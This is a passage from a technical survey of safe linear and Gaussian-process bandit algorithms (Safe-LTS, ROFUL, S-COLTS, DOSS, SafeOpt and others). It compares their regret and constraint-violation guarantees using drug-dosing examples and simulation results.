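where L bounds the length of the actions and S the length of the reward vector. With L = 1 this is the same κ as before, and it comes from the same step of scaling x\* back into the safe set. Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ in every coordinate reaches the required distance 16 per cent of the time.

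The regret of Safe-LTS is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors, which is √d times the bound for the enlarged ellipsoid. The extra √d comes from the random draw. The direction that matters is unknown, so the noise must be wide enough in every direction, and a vector with a typical entry of size κ in each of d coordinates has length about κ√d. Thompson sampling without a constraint has the same d^(3/2)√T bound, so the constraint adds only the factor κ.

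In simulations on 20 random four-dimensional problems with 10,000 rounds each, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as ordinary Thompson sampling given the true feasible set. Moradipari and colleagues also compared it with optimistic algorithms that choose from the same safe set. The version without enlargement always did worse than Safe-LTS. The version with an enlarged ellipsoid did better in many problems but badly in one that the paper shows in detail, and there was no proof at the time that it achieves √T regret.

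Hutchinson and colleagues have since supplied that proof, so the bad run is more likely due to a large constant than to a faster growth rate. Pacchiano and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their tests, where LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS in ten dimensions at limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and on unit balls in five and ten dimensions. Each result averages ten runs. Neither method seems to be better on every problem.

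Moradipari and colleagues suspect that constant wide noise is wasteful late in the run, when the safe set has almost reached the feasible set. In simulation, reducing the required distance linearly from κ to zero over the run lowered regret. They have no proof for this variant, and towards the end its noise falls below the level that even an unconstrained problem would require.

### Choosing a direction before a dose

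A fixed κ must be set in advance from worst-case quantities such as S_θ. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this by treating each action as a direction and a distance. The best action normally lies as far out as the limits permit, so the learner mainly has to find its direction.

ROFUL starts from the action x̃ in the outer set with the highest value of θ̂ᵀx + β·w(x). Because the outer set contains x\*, that value is at least θᵀx\* without enlarging the reward ellipsoid. ROFUL then scales x̃ down only as far as needed for it to lie in the conservative safe set or have length at most b/S_a, where S_a is the known bound on the length of a.

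In the two-drug example, drug two's lowest plausible toxicity is zero, so the outer set permits a full unit, with an optimistic reward of 1.0, compared with 0.32 for drug one. ROFUL therefore chooses drug two and gives the patient the 0.25 units that the conservative safe set allows. If drug two is the worse drug, with a reward of 0.4 per unit, ROFUL stops choosing it once the allowance falls to 0.05. That takes 16 times as much information as at the start, compared with 324 times for κ = 21.

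The regret in each round has two parts. The learner may have overrated x̃, and scaling x̃ down to xₜ costs reward. Let γ be the factor by which ROFUL scales x̃. The first part is at most 2β·w(x̃), which equals 2β·w(xₜ)/γ, and γ is never below b/S_a. The second part is at most (1 − γ)‖θ‖, and the shrinkage argument limits 1 − γ to 2β·w(xₜ)/b. Adding the two gives a total of at most

2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b · β·w(xₜ).

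For the enlarged ellipsoid, the corresponding factor 1 + κ equals 2(S_θ + b)/b. ROFUL therefore has the better bound when

S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b.

The left side is how much the learner overestimates the length of the reward vector, and the right side is how far the limit falls below S_a. With S_θ = S_a = 1 and a true length of 0.5, the factors at b = 0.8 are 3.75 for ROFUL and 4.5 for the enlarged ellipsoid. At b = 0.25, they are 12 and 10. These differences are small and upper bounds are often loose, so the condition is a rough guide at best.

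The simulations are broadly consistent with it. Hutchinson and colleagues ran 30 trials with large limits, drawn between 0.25 and 1, and 30 with small limits, drawn between 0.05 and 0.25. The problems had two dimensions and ten random directions, and the learner knew only that neither vector was longer than √2. With large limits, ROFUL had lower average regret than the enlarged ellipsoid. With small limits, the averages were similar, but the enlarged ellipsoid's regret varied less from trial to trial. For these problems, the formula sets κ between 3.8 and 12.3 at large limits and between 12.3 and 57.6 at small ones, so a very large factor did less damage than one might expect.

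If the best direction is clearly better than all others, the learner can settle on it. Suppose every feasible action in another direction has a reward at least g below the best. ROFUL then chooses a wrong direction at most

(32S²β²d/(b²g²))·log(1 + T/(λd))

times, where S is the larger of S_θ and S_a. A learner that knows g can run ROFUL until it has played one direction more often than this, then restart it with only the dose left to choose. The regret in the remaining rounds is of order √T with no dependence on the dimension. The same works with the enlarged ellipsoid. The constants are large, however. With S = λ = 1, b = 0.5, g = 0.1, d = 2, R = ½ and δ = 0.05, the bound on wrong choices in a run of a million rounds is 5.3 million, so it only becomes useful in much longer runs.

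### A fixed list of directions

When the learner has only k directions to choose from, such as single drugs or a few standard combinations, it can use a smaller radius. Hutchinson and colleagues' second algorithm, Safe-PE, works in phases, each twice as long as the last. Within a phase, it plays the safe action with the largest width. At the end of each phase, it drops directions whose estimated reward is too low and recalculates how far it can safely go in those that remain.

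The actions in a phase do not depend on the readings from that phase, so a simple error bound for each direction is enough. The bound then covers every dose in that direction, because the error and the width scale together. The resulting radius is

β = R√(2·log(4kJ/δ)) + √λ·S,

where J is the number of phases. For d = k = 10, 1,000 rounds and the usual baseline values, this is 5.24, compared with 11.29 for the radius that ROFUL uses.

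Ignoring logarithmic factors, Safe-PE has a regret bound of order √(dT)/b², compared with d√T/b for ROFUL. But ROFUL had lower regret in a simulation with ten dimensions and only the coordinate directions available. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that elimination algorithms often perform worse than optimistic ones in practice, despite having better bounds. One disadvantage of Safe-PE's design is that it recalculates its estimates from scratch in each phase.

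### Limits on several linked responses

Hutchinson and colleagues also extend these algorithms to the model with several responses, such as blood values. In this model, an unknown matrix A maps each action to n responses, which must stay in a known convex region.

The learner estimates each row of A and surrounds the estimated response to x with a box that extends β·w(x) in every coordinate. An action is in the conservative safe set if the whole box lies inside the region, and in the outer set if any part of the box does. The scaling argument works as before, except that the radius r of a ball around zero inside the region replaces b, and the corners of the box add a factor √n. The enlargement becomes

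κ = 1 + 2√n·S_θ/r.

With S_θ = 1 and r = 0.5, κ is 5 for one response and 9 for four. In 30 simulated trials with a ball-shaped region, ROFUL's regret divided by √t levelled off, as the theory predicts.

### Enlarging the ellipsoid to make it computable

So far we have assumed that the learner can always find the action with the highest optimistic value. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The safe set is convex and causes little trouble, but the objective θ̂ᵀx + κβ·w(x) is also convex, so it can have many local maxima at the corners or edges of the set. Ordinary linear bandits have the same problem. ROFUL has the further difficulty that its outer set may not be convex.

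With a fixed list of k directions, the maximization is easy because a convex function reaches its maximum along each direction at one of the two ends. LC-LUCB therefore only has to compare x₀ and the longest approved action in each direction.

For other action sets, the usual remedy is to enlarge the reward ellipsoid a second time by replacing it with the diamond described earlier. At each of the diamond's 2d corners the reward vector is fixed and the objective is linear, so the learner solves 2d convex problems and plays the best solution. The diamond extends up to √d times as far as the ellipsoid, which raises the regret bound from order d√T to d^(3/2)√T. In ten dimensions with κ = 9, the learner solves 20 problems per round and its reward region reaches 28 times as far as coverage requires.

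Safe-LTS has the same d^(3/2)√T bound but solves only one optimization problem per round, since its random draw already fixes the reward vector. That problem still includes the cone constraint of the conservative safe set.

### Sampling the constraint as well

Gangrade and Saligrama remove the cone constraint from the optimisation by perturbing the constraint estimate too. Their algorithm S-COLTS draws one random vector ζ per round and uses it twice:

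θ̃ = θ̂ + βV^−½ζ and ã = â − βV^−½ζ.

The learner then maximises θ̃ᵀx subject to ãᵀx ≤ b, which is a linear program if the action set is a polytope. The solution may be unsafe, so the learner moves from it in a straight line towards the known safe action x₀ until the mixture satisfies the original condition âᵀx + β·w(x) ≤ b. This step is a search over a single number. Safety depends only on this step and on coverage, so an unlucky draw of ζ can reduce reward but cannot cause a violation.

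The perturbed constraint plays a similar role to ROFUL's outer set. Gangrade and Saligrama credit Hutchinson and colleagues with the idea of scaling back. If ζ extends at least a distance 1 in the direction of V^−½x\*, the draw raises the estimated reward of x\* and lowers its estimated cost, each by at least β·w(x\*). This makes up for any underestimate of the reward and any overestimate of the cost, so the best feasible action, x\*, satisfies the perturbed constraint and appears at least as good as it is. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, ζ extends this far 16 per cent of the time, and the noise does not need the factor κ.

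Using the same ζ for every estimate matters when there are several constraints. If the reward and each of five constraints had its own independent draw, all six would have to be favourable at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 63,000. Gangrade and Saligrama note that earlier analyses of independent noise have regret bounds that grow exponentially with the number of constraints. With the shared draw, the bound depends on the number of constraints only through a logarithm. A learner with independent noise can still make progress in other ways, but in their small experiments the share of useful choices fell as they added constraints. A choice is useful if its reward falls short of the best by no more than the learner's uncertainty about it.

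S-COLTS must also ensure that its linear program has a solution. Unless the cost of x₀ is already known, the algorithm first plays x₀ until it has estimated the safety margin to within a factor of two, which takes a number of rounds proportional to the inverse square of the margin. Later it plays x₀ again whenever the uncertainty about x₀ exceeds a third of the estimated margin.

The regret of S-COLTS is of order d^(3/2)√T times the factor

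1 + (θᵀx\* − r₀)/(b − c₀).

Gangrade and Saligrama interpret this factor as the increase in regret that comes from always being safe, and state that it appears in all known regret bounds for hard enforcement. In LC-LUCB, a cautious version of the same ratio determines κ, so the user has to supply or estimate it in advance. In S-COLTS, the ratio affects the regret but is not a setting of the algorithm. The table gives the bounds and the work per round from Gangrade and Saligrama's comparison. F stands for this factor, and the regret column leaves out logarithms.

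| Method | Regret | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimistic choice | F·d√T | NP-hard problem |
| Optimistic choice with the diamond | F·d^(3/2)√T | 2d problems with cone constraints |
| Safe-LTS | F·d^(3/2)√T | one problem with cone constraints |
| S-COLTS | F·d^(3/2)√T | one problem with linear constraints |

The enlargement factor depends on which safe action the learner starts from. In the trial from the first section, with θ = (0.6, 0.6), a = (0.5, 0.7) and b = 0.4, the best feasible action x\* is 0.8 units of drug one, for a reward of 0.48. Starting from 0.5 units of drug one, the learner has a reward gap of 0.18 and a margin of 0.15, so the factor is 1 + 0.18/0.15 = 2.2. Starting from a zero dose gives the same factor, because both doses lie on the line to x\*, where the gap and the margin shrink in proportion. Starting from 0.4 units of drug two raises the factor to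 3.

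## Weaker and stronger guarantees, and what each costs

Hard enforcement requires a known safe action, and its regret bounds grow as that action's safety margin shrinks. Several weaker guarantees relax these requirements by allowing some violations. One stronger guarantee limits the cost each patient experiences, not just the mean cost.

Hard and soft enforcement differ in how much total violation they allow. Total violation is the sum, over all rounds, of the amount by which the action's mean cost exceeds the limit, where rounds within the limit count as zero. With several limits, only the largest excess in each round counts. Hard enforcement keeps this total at zero with high probability. Soft enforcement lets it grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round tends to zero.

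### Playing in the outer set

ROFUL and S-COLTS, from the previous section, first pick an ambitious action that may be unsafe and then scale it back. In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) study DOSS, an algorithm that plays the ambitious action without scaling it back. DOSS picks the action in the outer set and the vector in the reward ellipsoid that together give the highest reward.

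DOSS assumes only that some feasible action exists, and the learner doesn't have to know one. This can matter, as in an example from Gangrade and colleagues, when patients can tolerate a drug only with a proportional dose of a second drug, so the constraint is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. A zero dose satisfies this constraint but leaves no margin, so a hard-enforcement algorithm cannot start from it.

As with ROFUL, if the ellipsoids contain the true vectors, the optimistic reward of the chosen action xₜ is at least θᵀx\*. Its true reward is at most 2β·w(xₜ) below its optimistic reward, so the regret in that round is at most 2β·w(xₜ). The action is also safe under some vector in the constraint ellipsoid, and its cost under the true vector is at most 2β·w(xₜ) higher, so the violation has the same bound. Summing over T rounds gives total regret and total violation of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.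 Neither bound contains an enlargement factor or a safety margin.

In the two-drug example of the previous section, DOSS chooses drug two, as ROFUL does, but gives a full unit instead of a quarter. The true toxicity is 0.2, twice the limit. Because V grows with the square of the dose, the larger dose provides 16 times as much information, so the large initial violations soon shrink. Once the allowance for drug two has fallen to 0.02 per unit, DOSS gives 0.556 units if its estimate is still exact, and the toxicity is 0.111, still above the limit of 0.1.

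With a single beneficial drug, DOSS never gives less than the best feasible dose as long as the ellipsoids contain the true vectors. Its regret is therefore zero, and all its errors are violations. A learner that stays in the conservative safe set instead gives too little.

Something similar happens in higher dimensions when the action set and the feasible set are polytopes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, DOSS has regret of only order log²T, while its violations remain of order √T. If the learner knew the feasible set, it would always pick one of finitely many corners. Each wrong corner loses at least a fixed amount of reward, so the learner would stop picking wrong corners once its uncertainty was small enough. But when the constraint is unknown, the corners of the estimated set move from round to round.

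The proof identifies a corner by the d constraints that meet there, since there are only finitely many such combinations. DOSS picks wrong combinations so rarely that they add only order log²T to the regret. With the right combination, it mostly errs by going too far, which does not count as regret.

In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, an earlier version of the work, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) also consider a limit that only has to hold to within a tolerance ε. For any fixed ε > 0, the excesses above b + ε add up to order log²T. A designer could therefore give DOSS the limit b − ε, and the violations of the real limit b would add up to only order log²T. But the learner would then aim for a lower dose for the whole trial. In the first section's example, lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.38 cuts the best dose of drug one from 0.8 to 0.76 units and reduces the reward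 by 5 per cent.

### Replacing the NP-hard step

Each candidate for the constraint vectors defines a polytope of safe actions, and the outer set is the union of these polytopes. This union is generally not convex, and finding the best action in it is NP-hard. The diamond relaxation from earlier sections gives each unknown vector 2d candidates. With m constraints and a reward vector, the learner must solve one problem for each of the (2d)^(m+1) combinations. For nine dimensions and nine constraints, that is about 3.6 trillion problems per round.

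Gangrade and Saligrama avoid this by sampling. Their algorithm R-COLTS perturbs the estimates and solves the perturbed problem, as S-COLTS does, but repeats this several times per round. It then plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward, without scaling it back. A draw is favourable if its solution's perturbed reward is at least the true reward of x\*. The number of draws per round grows with log t, fast enough to keep the probability that any round lacks a favourable draw below a chosen δ.

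The width of the random draw in R-COLTS increases the bounds by a factor of √d, as in Safe-LTS, so the bounds on regret and violations are both of order d^(3/2)√T. Like DOSS, R-COLTS does not need a safe action, and its bounds hold even if no action has any slack.

With an overall failure probability of 0.1, R-COLTS makes 69 draws in round 1,000. For four dimensions and one constraint, the diamond relaxation requires solving only 64 problems, so sampling saves nothing in that round. Gangrade and Saligrama see an advantage for sampling even here, but their comparison leaves out the constant factors in the number of draws. Sampling's advantage becomes very large as constraints are added.

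E-COLTS makes only one draw per round. A single draw can leave no action that satisfies the perturbed constraints, so the algorithm also explores a fixed list of well-separated actions in turn, whether or not they are safe. It assumes that some action has positive slack, but the learner need not know which. Violations are again of order d^(3/2)√T. The regret bound multiplies this rate by F, the factor from the previous section that reflects the extra regret from always being safe, using the action with slack that gives the best bound. It also adds a term that grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack can multiply that term by 16.

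Gangrade and Saligrama tested the one-draw version for 50,000 rounds on a problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints. They left out forced exploration, which could have taken up nearly half of the rounds by the formula in their theorem, and used a random vector of length 0.5 instead of the 5.2 that the theory requires. Over 100 runs, the median regret was about 600, and the violations added up to roughly 3,300 per run. The average excess was therefore about 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27, so a total of order √T can still mean substantial violations in a run of this length. A second draw per round lowered the regret considerably and raised the violations slightly.

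On the same problem, neither S-COLTS nor Safe-LTS broke a limit in any of 100 runs, although their settings allowed a failure probability of 10 per cent. Both started from a known safe action.

### Why regret and violations cannot both be small

Gangrade and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which the larger of expected regret and expected violations is at least of order √T. Their proof uses only one drug, with a reward of 1 per unit, a toxicity limit of ¼, and doses from 0 to 1. The toxicity per unit is either (1 + h)/2 or (1 − h)/2 for some small h, so the best dose is 1/(2(1 + h)) or 1/(2(1 − h)), respectively.

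The two doses differ by slightly more than h. If the drug is the milder one, any dose below their midpoint loses at least h/2 in reward. If it is the more toxic one, any dose above the midpoint exceeds the limit by at least h/4. With noise of standard deviation 1, T readings determine the toxicity only to within about 1/√T. For h = 1/√T, the learner cannot reliably tell the two cases apart before the end, so in at least one of them it will often choose a dose on the wrong side of the midpoint. Each such choice loses reward or exceeds the limit by order 1/√T, so the total loss or excess is of order √T.

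With a million patients, the two toxicities are 0.5005 and 0.4995. A learner that always chose the wrong side would lose at least 500 in reward or exceed the limit by at least 250 in total. The problem would be easy if the constraint were known, because the other corners, a zero dose and a full unit, are clearly bad. The only difficulty is finding the edge of the feasible set ever more precisely. *Safely Optimal* (2026) shows a related difficulty for learners that only have to name the best safe policy at the end, where identifying that policy exactly is statistically unstable.

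A learner with zero violations must therefore have regret of order √T on some problems that would be easy with a known constraint. DOSS makes the opposite trade on polytopes, with regret of order log²T and violations of order √T. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve both totals. But Gangrade and colleagues show that DOSS, with at most mild changes, keeps both totals at order log²T in some cases where the learner does not have to locate the best action to arbitrary precision.

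A second lower bound for hard enforcement, by Pacchiano and colleagues (previous section), grows with the inverse square of the safety margin b − c₀. An informal argument explains the square. To test an action whose cost could be as high as 1, the learner can mix only a small share of that action into the safe one, roughly in proportion to b − c₀. The readings scale any difference in the untested action's cost by that share, so the learner needs about 1/(b − c₀)² readings to distinguish the difference from noise. Until then it earns little more than the safe action's reward r₀ per round, although the best action may earn close to 1.

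If r₀ is at most ½ and the margin shrinks like 1/√T, this bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Soft enforcement avoids the bound because the learner may try the new action at full strength.

LC-LUCB's regret bound matches the d√T part of Pacchiano and colleagues' bound up to logarithms and an extra factor for safety. S-COLTS's regret bound has an additive term with the same inverse-square dependence on the margin. R-COLTS's bounds have the right dependence on T but contain an extra √d, which Gangrade and Saligrama describe as common to all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits.

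### Averaging over a random choice

Another weaker guarantee lets the learner choose its action at random and applies the limit only to the average over that choice. Suppose a clinic has two fixed treatments and a toxicity limit of 0.4. Treatment one has a reward of 0.3 and a toxicity of 0.2, and treatment two has a reward of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.8. Under hard enforcement, every patient must receive treatment one. If the limit applies to the average, the clinic can give treatment two to a randomly chosen third of patients. This raises the average reward from 0.3 to 0.5 and the average toxicity from 0.2 to 0.4, but each patient in that third receives twice the permitted toxicity.

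Randomising between the two treatments helps here because no intermediate treatment is available. If the action set is convex, any weighted average of two actions is also available. With linear rewards and costs, playing that average gives the same mean reward and cost as choosing between the two actions at random with the same weights, so randomising gains nothing.

Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for this guarantee, OPLB, applies the usual cautious inequality to the mean action of each mixture. It starts from a known safe action, and its regret against the best feasible mixture has the same bound as LC-LUCB's regret. OPLB's optimisation can be intractable even for a finite list of directions, a case LC-LUCB handles easily.

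The weaker guarantee also lets the clinic learn about unrelated treatments, which is impossible under hard enforcement. If the safe treatment has a toxicity of 0.2 and no toxicity exceeds 1, the clinic can give an unknown treatment to a quarter of patients and keep the average toxicity at or below 0.4. For k such treatments, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm OPB only has to solve a linear program each round, and its regret is of order √(kT) times (1 − r₀)/(b − c₀), up to logarithmic factors.

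### Averaging over time

A cumulative constraint lets the learner save slack in one round and use it in a later one. In a knapsack bandit, the learner collects as much reward as it can before its actions use up a fixed budget. In a conservative bandit, the learner's total reward must stay above a set fraction of what a baseline would have earned. Pacchiano and colleagues note that in both cases the actions available now depend on what the learner did earlier.

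Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and the learner must earn at least 90 per cent of the baseline's total. After playing the baseline for 100 rounds, the learner has earned 50, which is enough to meet the requirement through round 111. It can therefore take 11 actions in a row that earn nothing, whereas a guarantee that applied to each round separately would rule out all of them.

Cumulative toxicity works the same way. If the limit is 0.4, a learner could alternate between a zero dose and a dose with toxicity 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the cumulative constraint holds. But if violations are counted round by round, they average 0.2 per patient, and their total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gangrade and colleagues object that giving one patient a placebo cannot make up for treating another unsafely.

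Any algorithm with a bound on violations in each round also has a bound on the cumulative excess, because cancelling excess against slack can only lower the total. DOSS therefore satisfies a cumulative constraint to within order d√T. A bound on the cumulative excess does not imply a bound on violations in each round. Much of the work on cumulative constraints assumes that a zero action is safe and that costs are never negative, but DOSS needs neither assumption.

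### Limiting the actual cost

Every guarantee so far limits a mean, so a dose can meet the limit and still harm a patient who reacts badly. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead limit the observed cost itself, including noise. In each round, the learner sees a patient's feature vector z and chooses an effective dose s between 0 and 1. The observed cost is the toxicity s(aᵀz + ε), so a higher dose increases both its mean and its variability.

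If the noise ε is R-sub-Gaussian, it exceeds R√(2·log(1/δ₁)) with probability at most δ₁. A dose that satisfies

s·(aᵀz + R√(2·log(1/δ₁))) ≤ b

therefore keeps the reading at or below b with probability at least 1 − δ₁. The learner does not know a, so it replaces aᵀz by the upper bound âᵀz + β·w(z).

If a patient has aᵀz = 0.5, the limit is 0.4 and R = 0.1, a learner that knew a could give 0.8 units when the limit applies to the mean. When it applies to the reading, the learner could give 0.54 units with δ₁ = 0.05, or 0.46 with δ₁ = 0.001. δ₁ applies to each patient separately, so a trial with 1,000 patients and δ₁ = 0.05 could have about 50 readings above the limit. To keep all 1,000 readings within the limit with probability 95 per cent, the designer can set δ₁ to 0.00005, which reduces the dose to 0.42 units.

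The allowance β·w(z) shrinks as the learner collects data, but the noise margin does not, because the next patient's reaction would be unpredictable even if the learner knew a exactly. The regret bound is of order d√T multiplied by 1 + SL/b, where L bounds the length of the feature vectors, and δ₁ does not appear in it. The bound measures regret against a learner that knows the parameters but must keep the same noise margin. In the example with δ₁ = 0.05, the reduction from 0.8 to 0.54 units therefore does not count as regret.

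The algorithm also needs no enlargement factor. Dividing a reading by the dose gives aᵀz + ε, with the same noise for every positive dose, so a tiny dose provides as much information as a large one and caution does not slow learning. This holds only if the noise in the reading is proportional to the dose, which would not be true of an instrument with a fixed measurement error.

In simulations, 0.02 per cent of the readings exceeded the limit. For a method that limits only the mean, the share was 24 per cent at the lowest limit tested and 13 per cent at the highest. This is consistent with that method's guarantee, because individual readings can exceed the limit while the mean stays within it.

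For yes-or-no side effects, the stronger guarantee adds little. The reading is 0 or 1, so every side effect exceeds any limit below 1. Keeping the reading within such a limit with probability 1 − δ₁ therefore means keeping the probability of a side effect below δ₁, which is an ordinary limit on the mean.

### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. F is again the price factor, in its cautious version for LC-LUCB and OPLB.

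| Guarantee | Where actions come from | What it needs | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (LC-LUCB) | conservative safe set | known safe action with slack | F·d√T | none |
| Soft (DOSS) | outer set | some feasible action | d√T, or log²T on polytopes | d√T |
| Soft (R-COLTS) | several randomly perturbed sets | some feasible action | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |
| Soft (E-COLTS) | one randomly perturbed set, plus exploration | some action with slack | F·d^(3/2)√T, plus a term for small slack | d^(3/2)√T |
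| In expectation (OPLB) | mixtures with a cautiously safe mean | known safe action with slack | F·d√T against the best mixture | none on average, possible for single actions |
| Cumulative (met by DOSS) | outer set | some feasible action | d√T | net excess of d√T |
| Actual cost | doses that leave room for noise | known bounds, noise proportional to dose | (1 + SL/b)·d√T | each reading exceeds b with probability at most δ₁ |

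### Which harms allow violations

Chen and colleagues defend soft enforcement by arguing that many limits are less strict than they look. A slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient, and engineers build wide safety factors into their components. A limit on a mean also allows some harm. If up to 10 per cent of patients may have a side effect, raising one patient's probability from 10 to 10.5 per cent adds 0.005 expected cases. The sum of the violations then bounds the expected number of side effects beyond what the limit allows, so it is sensible to keep that sum small.

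The argument fails when harm jumps at the limit. If a power line trips as soon as its load exceeds a threshold, a tiny excess is as bad as a large one, so the number of violations matters more than their sum. The bounds for DOSS do not limit that number. A violation of 0.001 in each of a million rounds adds up to 1,000, the same as √T, yet the line would trip every time. Gangrade and colleagues can replace the sum with other penalties, but only with ones that fall smoothly to zero as the excess does.

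Irreversible harm is also a reason for hard enforcement, because soft methods make their largest errors early. Before the first reading, the estimate is zero and the outer set excludes nothing, so DOSS may choose any action in the known action set. Only limits set in advance, such as maximum doses from animal studies, provide protection at that point.

Averaging is appropriate when the harm adds up or spreads over a population. A cumulative constraint fits a spending budget, and a limit in expectation could fit an app whose developer wants to limit the overall share of users who turn off notifications. But a battery that can overheat in a single charge needs a limit on its actual temperature.

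Hard enforcement does not always prevent the early harm, because someone has to find the safe action first. Gangrade and colleagues point out that the literature does not account for what this search requires. For example, if an earlier trial established the safe dose by giving some patients too much, the later trial can have zero violations only because its total excludes those patients.

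## Other ways to build a pessimistic safe set

The conservative safe set assumes that the cost is linear. If toxicity is instead the square of the dose, as in an earlier example, the set can include unsafe doses. Several other methods also play only actions they can certify as safe, but they replace the linear model, the ellipsoid or both.

### A Gaussian process in place of the linear model

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, used here to describe what the cost function c(x) might look like. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how closely the costs of two actions move together. Under the popular squared exponential kernel, this link is strong for similar doses and fades with distance, and a "length scale" determines how fast. Combining the kernel with the cost readings gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every action. The learner certifies x if

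μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ b.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) gives the safe set in this form, with a limit of zero. The ellipsoid is a special case because, with the kernel xᵀx′ and λ = 1, μ(x) is the least-squares estimate âᵀx and σ(x) is the width w(x). The two methods then certify the same actions if they use the same radius.

Other kernels make the learner less certain about untried actions. After thousands of readings at half a unit, a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.20 at 0.6 units and 0.55 at 0.8 units, where the linear model has almost none. This caution shrinks the safe set needlessly if the cost is linear, but if the cost is curved, the linear model's larger set may contain unsafe doses.

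A radius that is valid for all actions and all rounds requires a bound B on the size of the cost function, measured by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For a function of the form ∑ᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Under a squared exponential kernel, functions that vary sharply within a length scale have large norms. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive a radius from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. For λ = 1 it is

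β = B + R√(log det(I + K) + 2·log(1/δ)),

where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of past actions. With the linear kernel, the norm of aᵀx is the length of a, and det(I + K) equals det V. B then plays the role of S, and the formula becomes the determinant form of the ellipsoid's radius.

### How certified actions spread from a seed

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines a Gaussian process with a known limit L on how fast the function can change. It originally used a single function as both the reward and the safety measure, which had to stay above a threshold. In terms of costs, let u(x) be the upper confidence bound on the cost of x. Moving a distance D away from x can raise the cost by at most LD, so an already certified action x also certifies every action within a distance of

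(b − u(x))/L.

The learner starts from a seed, a set of actions known to be safe, and certifies more actions as the bounds improve. SafeOpt also intersects each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so its bounds never loosen. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints and proves safety by induction, showing that if all certified actions are safe, the actions certified from them in the next round are safe too.

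In the example with squared toxicity and a limit of 0.4, let doses run from 0 to 1, so L = 2 bounds the slope. The seed is a dose of 0.5, with a toxicity of 0.25. Suppose the learner's upper bound on the toxicity of each dose it tries is 0.02 above the true value. The seed's upper bound is then 0.27, which certifies doses up to 0.565. Trying that dose extends the range to 0.595, and the next step extends it to 0.608. The steps keep shrinking, and the range never passes 0.616 unless the error allowance falls below 0.02, although doses up to 0.632 are safe.

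SafeOpt considers two kinds of certified action. Potential maximisers might have the highest reward, and potential expanders might certify new actions if their costs were as low as the confidence bounds permit. SafeOpt plays whichever of these actions has the widest confidence interval, so it can try a dose with a mediocre reward, which a learner that only maximises reward might not do. StageOpt, described in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), first expands the safe set and then searches it for the best action.

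Hutchinson and colleagues observe that work on safe Gaussian process bandits typically assumes that the best action satisfies the safety constraint with some slack. This assumption helps because, in the example, a learner with a fixed accuracy of 0.02 can get close to a dose whose toxicity is exactly 0.4 but can never certify that dose as safe. The linear methods of the earlier sections also approach such an action only gradually, but their regret bounds include the reward lost in the meantime.

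Even if the best action satisfies the constraint with slack, a safe set expanded from the seed may not reach it when unsafe actions separate the two. In a simulation from *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), StageOpt and the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt could not reach the best action. SGP-UCB, which first plays random actions from the seed set, outperformed both once that set contained enough actions. With a linear cost and a convex action set, the feasible set is convex, so this separation cannot occur.

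### What happens when users choose the radius by hand

The formula for β requires knowing B, and older versions could give values so large that the learner barely explored. Fiedler and colleagues found that all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants known to them used a rule of thumb instead, such as a constant radius of 2, 3 or 4. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still calls β a hyperparameter, though that alone does not show that its value is unproven.

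To test the constant 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. On average, the true function left the confidence band at some point in 27 per cent of the data sets. The standard deviation of 39 percentage points suggests the band almost always held for some functions and usually failed for others. With a norm of 10, the formula's first term alone makes the radius at least 10.

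A function can leave the band without causing a violation, for example where its value is far from the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithms, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run. The table gives the results from the journal version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The last column shows how far the learner progressed from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

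| Method | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit only (LoSBO) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

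The formula's guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately, with a failure probability of at most 1 per cent in these tests. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below 1 per cent, at 0.859 per cent, but on the worst function more than one run in eight broke the limit, so the average could mislead a user who has only one machine to tune.

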